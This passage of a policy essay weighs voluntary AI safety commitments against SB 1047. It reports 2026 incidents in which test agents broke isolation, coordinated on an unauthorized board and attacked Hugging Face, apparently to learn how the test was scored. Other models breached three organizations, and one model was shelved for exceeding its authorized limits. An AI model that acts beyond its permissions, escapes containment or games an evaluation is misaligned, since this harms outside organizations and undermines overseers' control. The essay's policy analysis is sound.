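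In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's regular index of AI companies said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They called this "moving the goalposts". The institute had campaigned for SB 1047 and wants stricter rules, so its grades (a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind) call for some caution. But several months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had also noticed that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

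These promises changed, but the change of policy does not by itself show that Anthropic broke its pause pledge. To show that, a critic would need to point to a model that required a pause under the old policy and that Anthropic kept developing while that policy was still in force.

The Seoul commitments did not prevent such changes either. Their text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the pledge to hold back models that were too dangerous. The text does not clearly rule out dropping a pause, though doing so arguably goes beyond changing the "approach".

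A legislator voting in August 2024 could not have known that Anthropic would give up its pledge, but could have seen that this was possible from the Seoul text and from Anthropic's own policy, which the company could revise at will. Hank Dempsey had told the Assembly that private companies did not have adequate incentives to manage these risks. A pause that depends on having a lead over competitors illustrates the problem he described, because a company in a close race would have the most reason to continue.

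SB 1047 would still have let Anthropic change its policy, since developers could revise their safety and security protocols. But the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever was in the developer's protocol.

### Tests that went wrong, and a release that OpenAI stopped

In 2026, two companies disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organizations during safety tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. METR, the testing nonprofit, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 had joined the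 attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

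These incidents are evidence for both sides. The companies were testing for a danger they had promised to test for, and the results were alarming enough to act on. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training. Both companies published accounts of the incidents. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and both companies' tests had reached people who had never agreed to take part.

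The incidents do not necessarily break the 2023 and 2024 commitments, in which companies promised to test for dangerous abilities but said little about how to contain the tests. Some experts thought OpenAI might have broken its own later rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported doubts about whether the company had properly implemented a safeguard in its Preparedness Framework. The safeguard is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them during large-scale internal use.

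Experts had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the safeguards in that case. If a company and outside experts cannot agree on what a safety rule requires, the rule is too vague to be much of a substitute for a law. Critics of SB 1047 complained that it was vague too, but a court can decide what a vague law means.

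The best evidence that companies act on their own tests, and a strong example for the substitution argument, came in September 2026. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision was consistent with OpenAI's pledge at Seoul to hold back models that were too risky.

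OpenAI's decision to stop the release is weaker evidence about 2024. The company had just been through the Hugging Face attack, and by then California's SB 53 required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks or risk a fine. OpenAI may have acted for safety reasons alone, and might have done the same without any law. But its decision cannot show how a company would have treated an unwelcome test result in 2024, when its frameworks were entirely voluntary and no model had yet caused it this kind of trouble.
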